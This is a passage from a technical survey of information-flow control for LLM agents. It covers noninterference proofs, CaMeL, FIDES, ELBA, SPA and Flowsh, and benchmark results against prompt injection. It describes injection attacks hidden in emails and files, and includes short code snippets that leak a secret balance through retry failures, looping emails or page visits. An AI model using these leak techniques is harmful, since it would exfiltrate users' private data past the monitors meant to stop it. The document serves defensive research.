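Garby and colleagues also bound how far apart compatible subdistributions can be. Their measure is statistical distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. If $d_0$ and $d_1$ are the probabilities of getting no answer, then

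$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_o |\mu_0(o) - \mu_1(o)| \le \frac{d_0 + d_1}{2}$$

In the compatible example, the distance is half of $0.1 + 0.2$, or 0.15. The bound is half of $0.2 + 0.1$, also 0.15, so the example just satisfies it. In the incompatible example, the distance is 0.3, which exceeds the bound of 0.1. The quick test is equivalent to this inequality, as some algebra shows using $\max(a,b) = (a + b + |a-b|)/2$.

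If the program always returns an answer, the right-hand side is zero and TIPNI becomes Gray's condition. If the model is deterministic, each subdistribution either puts all its probability on one output or is empty, and TIPNI becomes ordinary termination-insensitive noninterference.

A proof for fixed seeds also gives TIPNI. If the two runs agree whenever both finish, then each seed yields at most one output, whether one run finishes or both. These outputs therefore form a subdistribution over the random choice of seed, and it is at least as large as both $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ at every output.

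If an observer can also notice that a run gave no answer, the distance including that outcome is at most the larger of $d_0$ and $d_1$. This bound is small when runs rarely end without an answer. For example, if an agent fails to answer at most 1% of the time, whatever the balance, an observer gains at most a 0.01 advantage per run in telling two balances apart.

The guarantee is very weak when runs often fail to finish. Consider a program that flips a fair coin, loops forever if the coin differs from a secret bit, and otherwise prints the coin. It prints 0 with probability 0.5 if the secret is 0, and 1 with probability 0.5 if the secret is 1. For each output, the larger of its probabilities under the two secrets is 0.5. These add up to 1, so the program satisfies TIPNI even though every run that finishes prints the secret.

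### The retry loop

Termination-insensitive guarantees are usually defended by arguing that a run can reveal only one bit by stopping. This argument holds only if nobody runs the program again with a different query, since each further run can reveal another bit.

Agents often rerun tasks. In CaMeL, the loop that handles failures is outside the interpreter that tracks labels. When a program fails, the loop prompts the model for another. Garby and colleagues point out that the new attempt starts with clean labels even though it depends on the previous error. CaMeL censors error messages to limit this dependence, but however little a message contains, the loop must still detect that the program failed.

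One bit per attempt is enough. Let the balance again be between 0 and 9,999:

1. The first program stops with an error if the balance is 5,000 or more, and otherwise finishes normally.
2. If it stopped, the next program tests for 7,500 or more. If it finished, the next one tests for 2,500 or more.
3. Each later program halves the remaining range in the same way.

After at most 14 programs, the sequence of successes and failures identifies the balance exactly, so the loop has the whole balance in a record that carries no secret label. Each program satisfies the termination-insensitive definition by itself, but that guarantee for one run does not extend to the loop. As with the skipped-branch leak, an attacker would first have to get the model to write these programs.

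The remedy is to write the loop in the language that tracks labels. An LLMbda program cannot catch a failed label check, so a loop written in LLMbda cannot respond to one. When an ordinary failure is returned as a value, the value keeps its label, and any conversation that receives it takes on that label. This makes retrying hard for honest agents too. Garby and colleagues' agent avoids the problem by rehearsing its program on made-up data, where an error reveals nothing about the real account. A user who restarts a failed agent by hand also creates a loop outside the program.

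An outsider who can watch a program's actions as they happen needs only one run:

```
for i in range(10000):
    send_email(plumber, str(i))
    if balance == i: loop_forever()
```

The loop counter is public and the secret branch writes nothing, so each email passes the label checks. The number in the last email is the balance. LLMbda's theorem doesn't cover this leak because the theorem is about the results of finished runs. In LLMbda, tools are functions that update a record inside the program, so emails sent during a run that never finishes don't appear in any result, even though a real mail server would already have delivered them.

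### The proof by skipping secret steps

Proving TIPNI requires finding a suitable $\omega$ for every program and every pair of inputs. Garby and colleagues construct $\omega$ by changing how programs run.

They took the idea from Geoffrey Smith and Rafael Alpízar, who studied an equivalent condition for programs with coin flips. Dominique Unruh had another equivalent for cryptographic games. Smith and Alpízar deleted every command that works on secrets from the program. The remaining program cannot depend on the secrets, and it finishes at least as often as the original because deleting a command can remove an endless loop but not introduce one. Alpízar's *Secure Information Flow via Stripping and Fast Simulation* (2011) developed this method for several languages and showed that it works in some cases where bisimulation, the usual technique of matching two runs step by step, fails.

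The model may write some of an LLMbda program's code while the program runs, so there is no complete text to delete from beforehand. Garby and colleagues therefore delete at run time. In their "skipping" version of the language, the program runs normally until a computation's label rises above what the observer may see. It then abandons that computation, returns an empty record in its place and continues.

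Let $\omega_0$ and $\omega_1$ be the subdistributions that skipping produces for the two inputs. The proof needs three facts about them:

- Skipping gives every visible outcome at least as much probability as the real program does, so $\mu_0 \le \omega_0$ and $\mu_1 \le \omega_1$.
- Skipping never uses the hidden data, so $\omega_0 = \omega_1$.
- The skipping version is still a program with random choices, so the total mass of its outcomes is at most 1.

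Together they give

$$\mu_0 \le \omega_0 = \omega_1 \ge \mu_1$$

and the shared middle term is the $\omega$ that the definition asks for. In the "paid" and "pending" example, skipping leaves out the step that depends on the balance and stops some of the runs. What is left is the model's original choice, with probability 0.5 for each word.

Most of the proof goes into the first fact. Replacing a secret computation with an empty record is harmless only if the real computation could not have changed anything public. The no-high-upgrade check on the conversation history ensures this by stopping any program before it extends a public conversation from inside a secret branch. Without the check, the replacement could omit a public message that the real run would have sent.

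Garby and colleagues wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language whose compiler also checks mathematical proofs. The skipping version has 76 rules. The checked theorem is somewhat more general than TIPNI because it also covers programs that raise the trust of chosen data.

Reading a label can itself leak information. The February version gives an example with three levels, here called public, internal and secret. Depending on an internal fact, a value is either internal or internal with a secret value inside. A public observer must not be able to distinguish the two cases. But if a program checks whether the value's label is at most internal, the result is public and differs between the cases, so it reveals the internal fact. Programs need such results to be public, because a policy check with a restricted result is not much use. One of the solutions in that version is an assertion that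 stops the program if the label is too high and otherwise returns no information. The leak then occurs through whether the program terminates, which the theorem permits.

### From the semantics to the running interpreter

A theorem about a formally defined language may not hold for the software that implements it. CaMeL's rules, for instance, are effectively defined by its Python code, and Garby and colleagues found that inserting an untrusted value into a string made the result trusted.

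The LLMbda interpreter is written in Lean so that theorems can be proved about the same function that runs the agents. This function makes no random choices. It takes an extra argument, an oracle, that maps each call number $i$ and conversation $c$ to a model response fixed in advance. In a live run, a small piece of code outside the proof gets each response by querying a real model over the network.

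The linking theorem applies to a random book, in which each entry is drawn independently using the model's probabilities for that conversation. When the interpreter runs with this book, the probability that it finishes with a particular value and conversation equals the probability that the semantics assigns to that outcome. In the coin example, a book with heads for the first call and tails for the second produces one head, and a random book has those entries with probability $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, as in the table.

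A fixed book serves as a fixed seed here, and averaging over books recovers the distribution. Each entry has a call number, so two identical questions can get different answers, which was not possible in the February version.

The theorem leaves less to trust than usual, but one still has to trust Lean, the code that contacts the model, and the assumption that the real model behaves like a randomly filled book.

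### Assumptions about the model

TIPNI holds for any table of response probabilities, so it covers a model that follows every instruction it finds in an email, and even one that an attacker has designed. The theorem restricts where the model's responses can go but does not change their content. If the stranger's email leads a model to recommend a bad plumber, the recommendation is correctly labeled "untrusted" but is still bad advice. The developer also has to label the sources correctly and put label checks at every sensitive sink.

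The table requires the response to depend only on the conversation. Suppose a provider keeps notes about each user and feeds them into later conversations. The assistant mentions the balance in a temporary copy of the conversation, which the tracker correctly labels secret. The assistant then discards the copy, but the provider's notes remain. When the assistant starts a new public conversation, the model may use those notes to mention the balance, and the tracker will label the response public.

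The draws must also be independent from one call to the next. In the greeting example, the extra question about the balance goes unnoticed only because the next random number looks like any other. If the software generates all its random numbers from a seed the attacker knows, the attacker can work out which of them produced the greeting, and so may learn whether the assistant asked the extra question.

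The theorem does not cover secrets in the model's weights, because the definition compares two runs of the same model on different labelled inputs. If a company has trained the model on the user's old bank statements, those statements are part of the model and have no label, so the tracker can label a response public even if it recites one of them. Integrity has the same limitation. Text that a stranger planted in the training data influences every response, but the tracker does not label any response untrusted because of it.

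### Explicit secrecy

Explicit secrecy, the weaker property that Costa and colleagues prove for confidentiality, separates what an agent does from the data it does it to. Each step of a run has some effect on the stored data, and composing these effects gives a function $g$ for the whole run. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if, for any two stores $d_1$ and $d_2$ with the same public contents,

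$$g(d_1) \text{ and } g(d_2) \text{ have the same public contents}$$

To check noninterference, we would run the agent again on $d_2$ and let it make different choices, whereas to check explicit secrecy we replay its original choices on $d_2$. Suppose the assistant visits a debt adviser's public website when the account holds 90, and the site records the visit. Replaying that visit with 4,310 in the account leaves the same record, so explicit secrecy holds. The adviser can still infer something about the balance, because the assistant would not have visited with 4,310 in the account.

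There are good practical reasons to accept this. Costa and colleagues point out that TaintDroid, an information-flow tracker for Android phones, and several web browsers made the same tradeoff. Also, an ordinary app leaks a large secret through branches only if a programmer deliberately makes it do so.

The formal definition of explicit secrecy allows more than that example suggests, because it counts the planner's state and the latest message as part of what the agent does, rather than as data. If the model reads the balance and then writes "4310" into an email, the replay treats "4310" as a fixed argument of the email call and sends the same text whatever the account contains. Read literally, explicit secrecy therefore allows this email. The label rules in FIDES are stricter and would block it, since the join rule marks the email secret and the permitted-reader rule then prevents it from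 going to the stranger.

Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as they normally are in an agent that runs code written by a model. A small change to one rule would make LLMbda ignore control flow, so that calling a secret function no longer raised the program-counter label. Because LLMbda implements conditionals as function calls, `if secret then true else false` would then return a public copy of the secret.

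Larger secrets take only a little more code:

```
for i in range(10000):
    if balance == i: visit_page(i)
```

The page number comes from the public loop counter, so a tracker that ignores the branch detects no secret in the call. The program visits only one page, but the site's operator can learn the whole balance from the page number. A reviewer might well spot these two lines in an app that thousands of people install, but a model can write them for a single request, and the agent may run them before anyone has looked at them.

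## Agent designs that enforce flow rules

After the single-label planner of Costa and colleagues reads the plumber's email, it treats even the harmless message to the accountant as untrusted. More elaborate designs label each value separately and control which values reach the planner. They differ in where they store the labels and when they check them.

### The dual-model pattern

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that can only return values. Ordinary software stores each value in a variable and shows the privileged model only the variable's name.

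On the plumber's invoice, a run goes like this:

1. The planner requests this morning's email from the plumber, and the software stores it as `email_1`.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model for the amount and account number in `email_1`, and the software stores the answer as `bill`.
3. The planner requests a payment of `bill.amount` to `bill.account`, and the software fills in the values.
4. The planner looks up the balance and sends it to the accountant.

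The hidden line reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send money or mail. But the line may cause that model to return the stranger's account number, and the third step then pays the stranger. *SPA* points out that this kind of attack needs no instruction, because an email that states the wrong account number has the same effect. The pattern protects the choice of actions but not their arguments. It has no labels, so nothing at the third step checks where the account number came from.

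### CaMeL and Randori

CaMeL adds that check. Its planner turns the user's request into a complete Python program before the agent reads any data. For the invoice, the program might be:

```
email = get_email(sender="plumber", day="today")
bill = ask_quarantined("amount and account number", email)
send_money(bill.account, bill.amount)
send_email(accountant, get_balance())
```

An interpreter runs the program and attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may receive it. These records, called capabilities in CaMeL, serve as labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies that tool's policy. A policy that requires a trusted account number stops the program at the third line.

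If the policy had allowed the payment, the fourth line would have passed too. The planner wrote that line using only the user's request, so the balance is secret but still trusted, unlike in the single-label planner.

*SPA* notes that such policies can express more than label comparisons can, but that the guarantee then depends on someone writing every tool's policy correctly. The guarantee also depends on the interpreter, which has the skipped-branch leak. CaMeL has no proof like the one for LLMbda.

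Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, has the same division between two models. Its planner writes a program, rehearses it on made-up data and then runs it on the real account. Values in the LLMbda interpreter have labels, which the tools check. For example, the file-reading tool marks its output untrusted, and the payment tool stops the program if an argument is untrusted. A plan may also endorse a value, but the planner must decide to do so before it sees any outside data. Randori can therefore pay the plumber if its plan endorses the account number.

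### Hiding results in FIDES

FIDES keeps the conversation loop, so its planner chooses each tool call after seeing some of the previous result. When a tool returns data, FIDES adds each field to the history only if the field's label would not raise the history's label. It stores the other fields in variables.

If the mail server has authenticated the sender of the invoice, the planner sees the sender's address, but a variable name such as `#read_emails_0.body` replaces the text. FIDES would also hide the balance, because it is secret and the history is public. The planner can still email the balance to the accountant by passing the name of the variable that holds it.

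When FIDES runs a tool call, it replaces each variable name with the variable's contents and their label. The payment call is then trusted although its account number is not, so a policy can treat the two differently. For a message, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring the call and recipient to be trusted but allowing an untrusted body. For a payment, the trusted-action rule also checks the arguments, so it still refuses the call. The policies in their evaluation did not check whether tool arguments were trusted. Such a policy lets the assistant pay the plumber, but would also let it pay a stranger if the quarantined model returned the stranger's account number.

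Sometimes the planner needs the contents of a variable. A tool called `inspect` copies the contents into the history and raises the history's label. Another tool, `query_llm`, sends the variable to a quarantined model and stores the answer in a new variable. The planner can restrict the answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no, and then inspect only the answer. A policy may allow one untrusted yes or no in the history even if it would not allow a whole email.

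### Checking generated code by its types

In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the model writes programs in Haskell, where a program's type specifies which effects it may have, such as writing files or using the network. The developer supplies a small library and the type that the program must have. If the program calls a function with an effect that type doesn't allow, the compiler rejects the program before it runs, and the model tries again.

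One example is an agent that compiles bibliographies. Its file-writing function accepts only entries of a type that the model cannot construct and can get only by fetching them from the publication database DBLP. On 100 test tasks, none of this agent's 925 citations had invented details, compared with 19 of 1,002 for an ordinary agent with web search. The policy here prevents the model's own errors, with no attacker involved.

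The implementation, first called TypeGuard and now ELBA, uses LIO, an existing Haskell library for information flow. LIO keeps a current label for the running computation, raises that label when the computation reads data, and throws an error on a forbidden write. The compiler ensures that generated code can reach the tools only through LIO, but LIO compares the labels at run time.

A program that reads the plumber's email directly therefore becomes untrusted and cannot pay anyone. The program can avoid this by reading the email in a separate computation, which returns a sealed value with its own label and leaves the program's label unchanged. The program can then still send the accountant's message from a trusted context. The separate computation may be another agent with tools, since LIO checks its calls too. That agent could follow a link in the email to download the invoice, which a quarantined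 model without tools could not do.

TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, does more of its checking before the program runs. As Garby and colleagues describe it, Scala 3's type system tracks which effects each piece of generated code may use. The compiler rejects code that would route classified data to an unauthorised effect, such as a network request. If a program passed the balance to such a request, it would fail to compile and so would never look up the balance.

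Both TACIT and ELBA let the model read data and then write more code. Neither relies on the planner finishing its plan before seeing untrusted text.

### When the data must choose the next step

Planning first rules out some legitimate tasks. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a final answer solves it whatever the stored data contain. Let $D$ be the set of possible data stores, and let $S(d)$ be the set of sequences that solve the task when the store is $d$. The condition is

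$$\bigcap_{d \in D} S(d) \neq \varnothing$$

Paying the plumber's invoice meets this condition if a quarantined model can extract the amount and account number. The task "Create a calendar event if one of my emails asks for a meeting" fails it, because whether the right sequence includes a calendar call depends on what the emails say.

By this definition, 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks are data-dependent, compared with 43.8% of its banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks.

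A fixed program can still handle many of these tasks with a branch. For the meeting request, CaMeL's planner can write an `if` whose condition comes from the quarantined model. Tasks are difficult when the data specify an action the planner could not foresee, as in "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app".

If a planner writes a plan general enough to handle any instruction, outside text can again control which tools run, which planning first was meant to prevent. One AgentDojo banking task is to read a file and follow its instructions. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on it without policy checks, the planner wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so which tools ran depended on the file's text. An attacker who put text in the file could therefore choose the tools, and two attacks succeeded this way.

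### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues measured FIDES and their single-label planner on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. These are the percentages of tasks completed without an attack, averaged over five runs:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-label planner, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Single-label planner, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
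| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With the checks on, hiding results recovers part of the loss everywhere except in travel. Most travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context, so the single-label planner loses nothing there. GPT-4o also often mishandles the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Results also vary between runs, and the reported spread for FIDES without checks was 10 points in travel and 10.8 in banking.

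Without checks, 152 injections in the security test succeeded against the single-label planner and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. (AgentDojo's own scoring counted three against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues rejected those after reviewing them by hand.) The result with checks depends on the labels, which Costa and colleagues assigned using a list of attack targets that nobody has for a real mailbox. They marked a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, so every attack began in text that already had the right label.

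Garby and colleagues compared Randori with CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking suite, which has 16 user tasks and 9 attacks. They ran every task, and every pairing of a task with an attack, three times. A complete set is therefore 48 runs without an attack and 432 with one. The results for GPT-5.2, with 95% confidence intervals, are:

| | Completed, no attack | Completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, checks on | 36 of 48 (75% ± 18.9) | 281 of 432 (65% ± 6.7) |
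| CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 (66.7% ± 23.4) | 96 of 135 (71.1% ± 7.7) |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 (37.5% ± 26.6) | 70 of 233 (30% ± 8.1) |

Turning on the policies nearly halves the number of tasks CaMeL completes. Randori completes twice as many as CaMeL with policies on. Without an attack, the intervals are so wide, with only 16 different tasks, that even those for Randori and CaMeL with policies on overlap. The gap under attack is clearer, but many of CaMeL's attacked runs never finished, and the ones that did may not be typical.

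Some of Randori's advantage over CaMeL probably comes from allowing more flows rather than from its design. Randori implements only a subset of CaMeL's policies, and its plans may endorse data that CaMeL's policies would block.

Task completion fell similarly on the Slack suite. In the first version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues reported that TypeGuard with GPT-5.4 completed 15 of 21 tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. CaMeL fell from 15 to 7. With policies on, the 95% interval for the difference between the two systems ran from 15.1 percentage points in CaMeL's favour to 24.1 in TypeGuard's, so the result doesn't establish which system completes more tasks. Many of the tasks require flows that no secure policy would allow, such as forwarding the contents of an untrusted channel to a user mentioned in it.

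ELBA's advantage over CaMeL is clearer in the current version of the paper. With GPT-5.4, ELBA falls from 16 tasks to 10 and CaMeL from 17 to 5. Under AgentDojo's default attack and with policies on, ELBA completed 51 of 105 runs and CaMeL completed 23. The interval for the difference is 17.4 to 35.3 percentage points. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because its model writes more programs after seeing data.

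### Attacks that planning first already defeats

An agent can score high on security because of the order in which it plans and reads, rather than because it checks flows. Garby and colleagues sorted the banking suite's 144 pairs of tasks and attacks to separate these two causes.

In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool call or a file that the program for the user's task would never include. For instance, the user asks for a summary of recent transactions and the attacker wants a transfer. A program written before the agent reads the transactions contains no payment, so the attack fails even if nothing has a label. In the other 47 pairs, the program contains calls that the attacker could use. In the plumber's invoice example, the program pays whatever account the email gives.

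An agent that plans first but doesn't check flows should therefore resist about 67% of the pairs. An overall score also hides failures in the flow checks. If the checks failed on 5 of the 47 pairs, they would miss about 11% of the attacks they are meant to stop, yet the overall score would be 96.5%.

The measured results give the number of completed runs in which the attack failed. There were again three repetitions, so a complete set is 291 runs for the 97 pairs and 141 for the 47. MiMo-v2.5 is the other model on which Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL.

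| | 97 pairs | 47 pairs | 95% interval for the 47 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 291 of 291 | 139 of 141 | 90–99.8% |
| CaMeL, policies off, GPT-5.2 | 98 of 99 | 141 of 141 | 92.4–100% |
| CaMeL, policies off, MiMo-v2.5 | 240 of 241 | 138 of 141 | 88.9–99.6% |
| CaMeL, policies on, GPT-5.2 | 97 of 97 | 134 of 134 | 92.4–100% |
| CaMeL, policies on, MiMo-v2.5 | 216 of 216 | 141 of 141 | 92.4–100% |

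CaMeL failed on two of the 97 pairs, in the runs where its planner wrote a loop over all the tools. Randori failed twice in 1,296 attacked runs across three models. Both failures were payments to an account specified in a file whose contents the plan had endorsed.

CaMeL with GPT-5.2 resisted every attack on the 47 pairs even with its policies off, so a perfect score on these pairs is not evidence that enforcement had any effect. The models probably ignored much of the injected text. Zhou and colleagues saw the same on Slack, where both ELBA and CaMeL resisted all 105 standard injections with every model tested, with or without policies.

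They therefore ran a harsher test that forced the model into compromise. ELBA then resisted 57.8% to 84.5% of the injections without policies, depending on the model, and all of them with policies. This is much better evidence for the flow checks than the standard attacks provide.

For TACIT and ELBA, all 144 pairs would be like the 47, because their models write code after reading untrusted text. Garby and colleagues report that TACIT resisted injection in all but one of 1,926 AgentDojo trials. In that trial, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's scoring matched the attacker's text in the quotation. CaMeL's designers reported two successful injections in their evaluation. One was a similar quotation, and the other was a payment requested by a document, which they consider outside their threat model.

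### Stored results and later requests in SPA

A user may make related requests on different days. *SPA* gives the example of an agent that fetches an invoice on Monday and stores its details. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If Tuesday's planner reads the stored text, a hidden instruction can change the plan, even if it didn't on Monday. If the planner doesn't read the text, a false account number can still go straight into the payment.

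SPA runs the planner once per request to write a plan from six kinds of step: retrieving a stored value, calling a tool, querying a quarantined model, showing something to the user, branching and looping. SPA then works out the labels for the entire plan and checks them before it runs any tool. If a tool call fails the check, SPA runs nothing and does not ask for another plan, because retrying could produce an unsafe plan that passes.

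For the plumber's invoice, the untrusted account number makes SPA reject the whole plan, so the accountant gets no message either. CaMeL would carry out any actions that came before the forbidden line. Rejecting the plan in advance avoids half-finished tasks, but it also blocks all the permitted steps when only one is forbidden.

SPA stores each result as a value, its label, and a description of its format and meaning. The planner that produced the result wrote the description without seeing the value, and later planners see only this description. On Tuesday, the planner can therefore write a step that retrieves "the account number from the plumber's invoice" without seeing the number. When the number is retrieved during execution, it still has Monday's untrusted label, so the payment check still rejects it.

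To test this, the researchers turned AgentDojo's 97 user tasks into episodes of two to five requests each. They used GPT-5.4-nano as the planner.

| | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Original tasks, with label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Episodes, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Episodes, with label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

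Attacks almost never succeeded even without the label checks, so this test again gives more evidence about planning first than about enforcement. Enforcement greatly limited what the agent could do, because SPA rejected about 53% of the plans for the original tasks. With checks on, later plans retrieved a value they needed from an earlier request 89.9% of the time when that request had stored it, and 73.4% of the time when the cases in which it had stored nothing are included.

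The test provides little evidence about delayed attacks because, as *SPA* cautions, its injected text was not designed to wait for a later request. Attack success rose only from 0.3% to 0.6% when later planners could read the stored values with label checks off.

SPA can also hide the descriptions of the installed tools from the planner, since attackers can place injections there too. The planner then invents the tools it needs, and SPA tries to match them to real ones. This matching failed in about three quarters of the trials, and without label checks the agent completed only 14.1% of the original tasks.

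### Following data through a shell

All these designs must determine what a tool call will do before they allow it. A shell, which runs typed commands, makes this very hard. Suppose the invoice arrives as a PDF and the assistant runs a script to compare it with the user's bank statements. The command names the script, but not the files the script will open or the servers it will contact.

Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, therefore built a shell that observes commands as they run. Flowsh keeps labels on files and network addresses, and a separate label for each running command. If the agent's context has label $\ell_{\text{ctx}}$ and the command opens the files $F$ and contacts the addresses $E$, the command's label is

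$$\ell_{\text{ctx}} \sqcup \bigsqcup_{f \in F} \text{label}(f) \sqcup \bigsqcup_{e \in E} \text{label}(e)$$

Flowsh applies the join rule to the inputs that the operating system records for each command. A command also takes on the labels of any variables it receives from the planner. The rule remains cautious because opening a file counts as reading all of it. If the monitor loses a record, Flowsh gives the command the highest label.

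Flowsh holds a command's file changes in a temporary layer until the command ends, then applies them if the policy allows and otherwise asks the user. It can't take back a network request, so a proxy checks each one before sending it. In the evaluation, the proxy allowed a request if the command's label was trusted or if the destination was permitted to read everything the command had read. If the hidden line in the invoice leads the assistant to upload the bank statements to a stranger's server, the proxy blocks the request because the command's label is untrusted and secret.

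Flowsh attaches the command's final label to the output it returns to the agent and to the files the command changed, so later sessions inherit the labels. It doesn't relabel files that the command left unchanged, so a script that skips a write because of a secret can still cause the skipped-branch leak.

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, each run three times, and on 19 attacks. They assumed that the attacker dictates the model's output once injected text reaches the model, so the model's own resistance could not improve the scores. For comparison, they also tested three ordinary sandboxes, which restrict files and network addresses by fixed lists, and a simple tracker that marks all shell output as untrusted and secret.

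| | Completed, with approver | Requests per completed task | Completed, no approver | Successful attacks, no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 49 of 51 | 6.7 | 48 of 51 | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 39 of 51 | 5.7 | 39 of 51 | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 24 of 51 | 0 | 24 of 51 | 0 of 39 |
| Simple tracker | 31 of 51 | 1.8 | 18 of 51 | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 45 of 51 | 1.2 | 30 of 51 | 0 of 40 |

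The test used an ideal approver that denied every request the attack had influenced and granted all others. People are less careful. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent. Fewer requests may help users pay attention to each one, but the study did not test this.

Completed tasks also took 17% to 34% longer with Flowsh than with the lax sandbox, both on the office tasks and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 programming and system tasks. When an approver was available, agents completed 67.8% of the Terminal-Bench runs with Flowsh and 77.5% with the lax sandbox, but Flowsh made only 0.4 requests per completed task, compared with 9.7 for the lax sandbox.

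Without an approver, Flowsh failed mostly on office tasks that needed both untrusted and secret data, such as the plumber's invoice and the bank balance. It completed 6 of 27 runs of these tasks without an approver and 21 of 27 with one. It completed all 24 runs of tasks whose inputs were entirely trusted or entirely public.

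## Declassification and endorsement

Noninterference allows no exceptions, but most useful programs need some. For example, when a cash machine checks a four-digit PIN, the guess 1234 gets the answer "correct" if the PIN is 1234 and "wrong" if it is 5678. The public answer depends on the secret, which noninterference forbids. A checker that satisfied noninterference would have to answer each guess the same way whatever the PIN was, so it couldn't tell a right guess from a wrong one.

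The integrity version of the condition likewise forbids paying the plumber, since the user wants an untrusted email to determine where the money goes.

Declassification and endorsement are deliberate changes to labels. Declassification lowers a secrecy label so that a program may release chosen information. Endorsement raises the trust of data from an untrusted source so that a program may use it where it needs trusted data. Both give up part of the security guarantee, and most of the theory is about how to preserve the rest.

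### Four questions about a release

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, classify the goals of this research by four questions: what information a system releases, who releases it, where in the system, and when. The same questions apply to endorsement. For the assistant, good answers might be:

| | Telling the accountant the balance | Paying the plumber |
|---|---|---|
| What | The balance, but no list of transactions | The account number and amount, but nothing else in the email |
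| Who | The user, by asking for it | The user, by asking for it |
| Where | In the one call that emails the accountant | In the step that fills in the payment |
| When | Once, after the payment | Only if the user asked before the assistant read the email |

A mechanism can control some aspects of declassification well and others badly. When Flowsh, the monitored shell, blocks a network request, the agent can retry and ask the user to allow it. Kim and colleagues limit each approval to one label, one destination and a single command. This controls who, where and when, but controls "what" only loosely, because the command may send that destination anything the label covers. A user who means to send one figure to the accountant's server may also have approved sending a year of bank statements.

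Sabelfeld and Sands also propose principles for checking a definition of safe release. One of them, non-occlusion, is that a permitted release must not hide a different leak. For example, if a test ignores the balance everywhere because the accountant is allowed to have it, the test would also miss the balance in a message to the stranger.

### Robust declassification

Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced robust declassification, which addresses the question of who. An attacker who can supply input must not be able to influence what the system releases, or whether it releases anything. Let $R(s, a)$ be what the attacker observes when the secret is $s$ and the attacker's text is $a$. (For a system that samples, $R$ is a probability distribution.) The condition is

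$$R(s,a) = R(s',a) \;\Rightarrow\; R(s,a') = R(s',a') \quad \text{for all } s, s', a, a'$$

If the attacker cannot tell two secrets apart after sending one text, then sending a different text must not let the attacker tell them apart. This condition compares four runs, one for each combination of secret and text, rather than the two runs compared in noninterference.

Suppose $a$ is an ordinary advertisement and $a'$ contains a hidden request for the balance. After the advertisement, the stranger observes the same thing whether the account holds 4,310 or 90. If the assistant obeys the hidden request, the stranger can tell these balances apart, so the assistant violates the condition. Robustness limits the attacker's control over a release but not its size. An assistant that published the balance every morning would satisfy the condition, because the stranger's text would make no difference.

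Agents can enforce a form of robust declassification with the labels they already have. Costa and colleagues point out that the trusted-action rule does this when used without the permitted-reader rule. Flowsh's network policy allows a command that satisfies either rule, so secret data can reach an unauthorised reader only when no untrusted data has influenced the command.

This policy assumes that the user intended any decision that untrusted data did not influence. That is reasonable when the user typed the recipient's address, but less so when the model chose it. If the model misreads the request and mails the balance to a different accountant, the decision is still labeled trusted and the policy allows the message.

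### Nonmalleable information flow

The PIN check fails the robustness condition too, because an attacker at the keypad chooses the guess. The guess 1111 doesn't distinguish the PINs 1234 and 5678, but the guess 1234 does. The usual solution is to endorse the guess, which means accepting that whoever types it may choose which fact about the PIN the check reveals.

But a program should not endorse every guess. If a flaw lets someone submit a copy of the stored PIN as the guess without being able to read it, the machine answers "correct" even though that person doesn't know the PIN.

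Ethan Cecchetti, Andrew Myers and Owen Arden proposed nonmalleable information flow control in 2017 to rule this out. It combines robust declassification, which makes lowering secrecy depend on trust, with transparent endorsement, which makes raising trust depend on secrecy. Under transparent endorsement, a program may not endorse data that its supplier could not have read, so it may endorse a typed guess but not a copied PIN.

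The same problem can arise in an agent. Suppose a stranger's invoice gives the amount due as "the full balance", and a quarantined model reads the invoice together with the account record. It returns 4,310, labelled untrusted and secret. The stranger determined how to compute this number but could not have read it, so transparent endorsement forbids raising its trust. If a system endorsed it anyway, Flowsh's "or" policy would release the now-trusted secret to anyone, even though the policy is a robust rule for declassification.

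### The endorse rule in LLMbda

LLMbda, the language for agents with a machine-checked noninterference theorem, has an explicit `endorse` construct. It takes a target label $t$ and a value $v$ and returns the same value with a new label:

$$\text{label(result)} = pc \sqcup \langle \text{trust}(t),\ \text{secrecy}(v) \rangle$$

The trust part comes from the target and the secrecy part from the value's old label. The result is then joined with the program-counter label. With "trusted and public" as the target, the rule gives:

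| Value's label before | Program-counter label | Label after |
|---|---|---|
| untrusted, public | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| untrusted, secret | trusted, public | trusted, secret |
| untrusted, public | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |

The second row shows that `endorse` cannot make a secret public, even when the target label is public. The third row covers code that a model wrote after reading a stranger's email. Such code runs with an untrusted program-counter label, so any `endorse` it contains has no effect.

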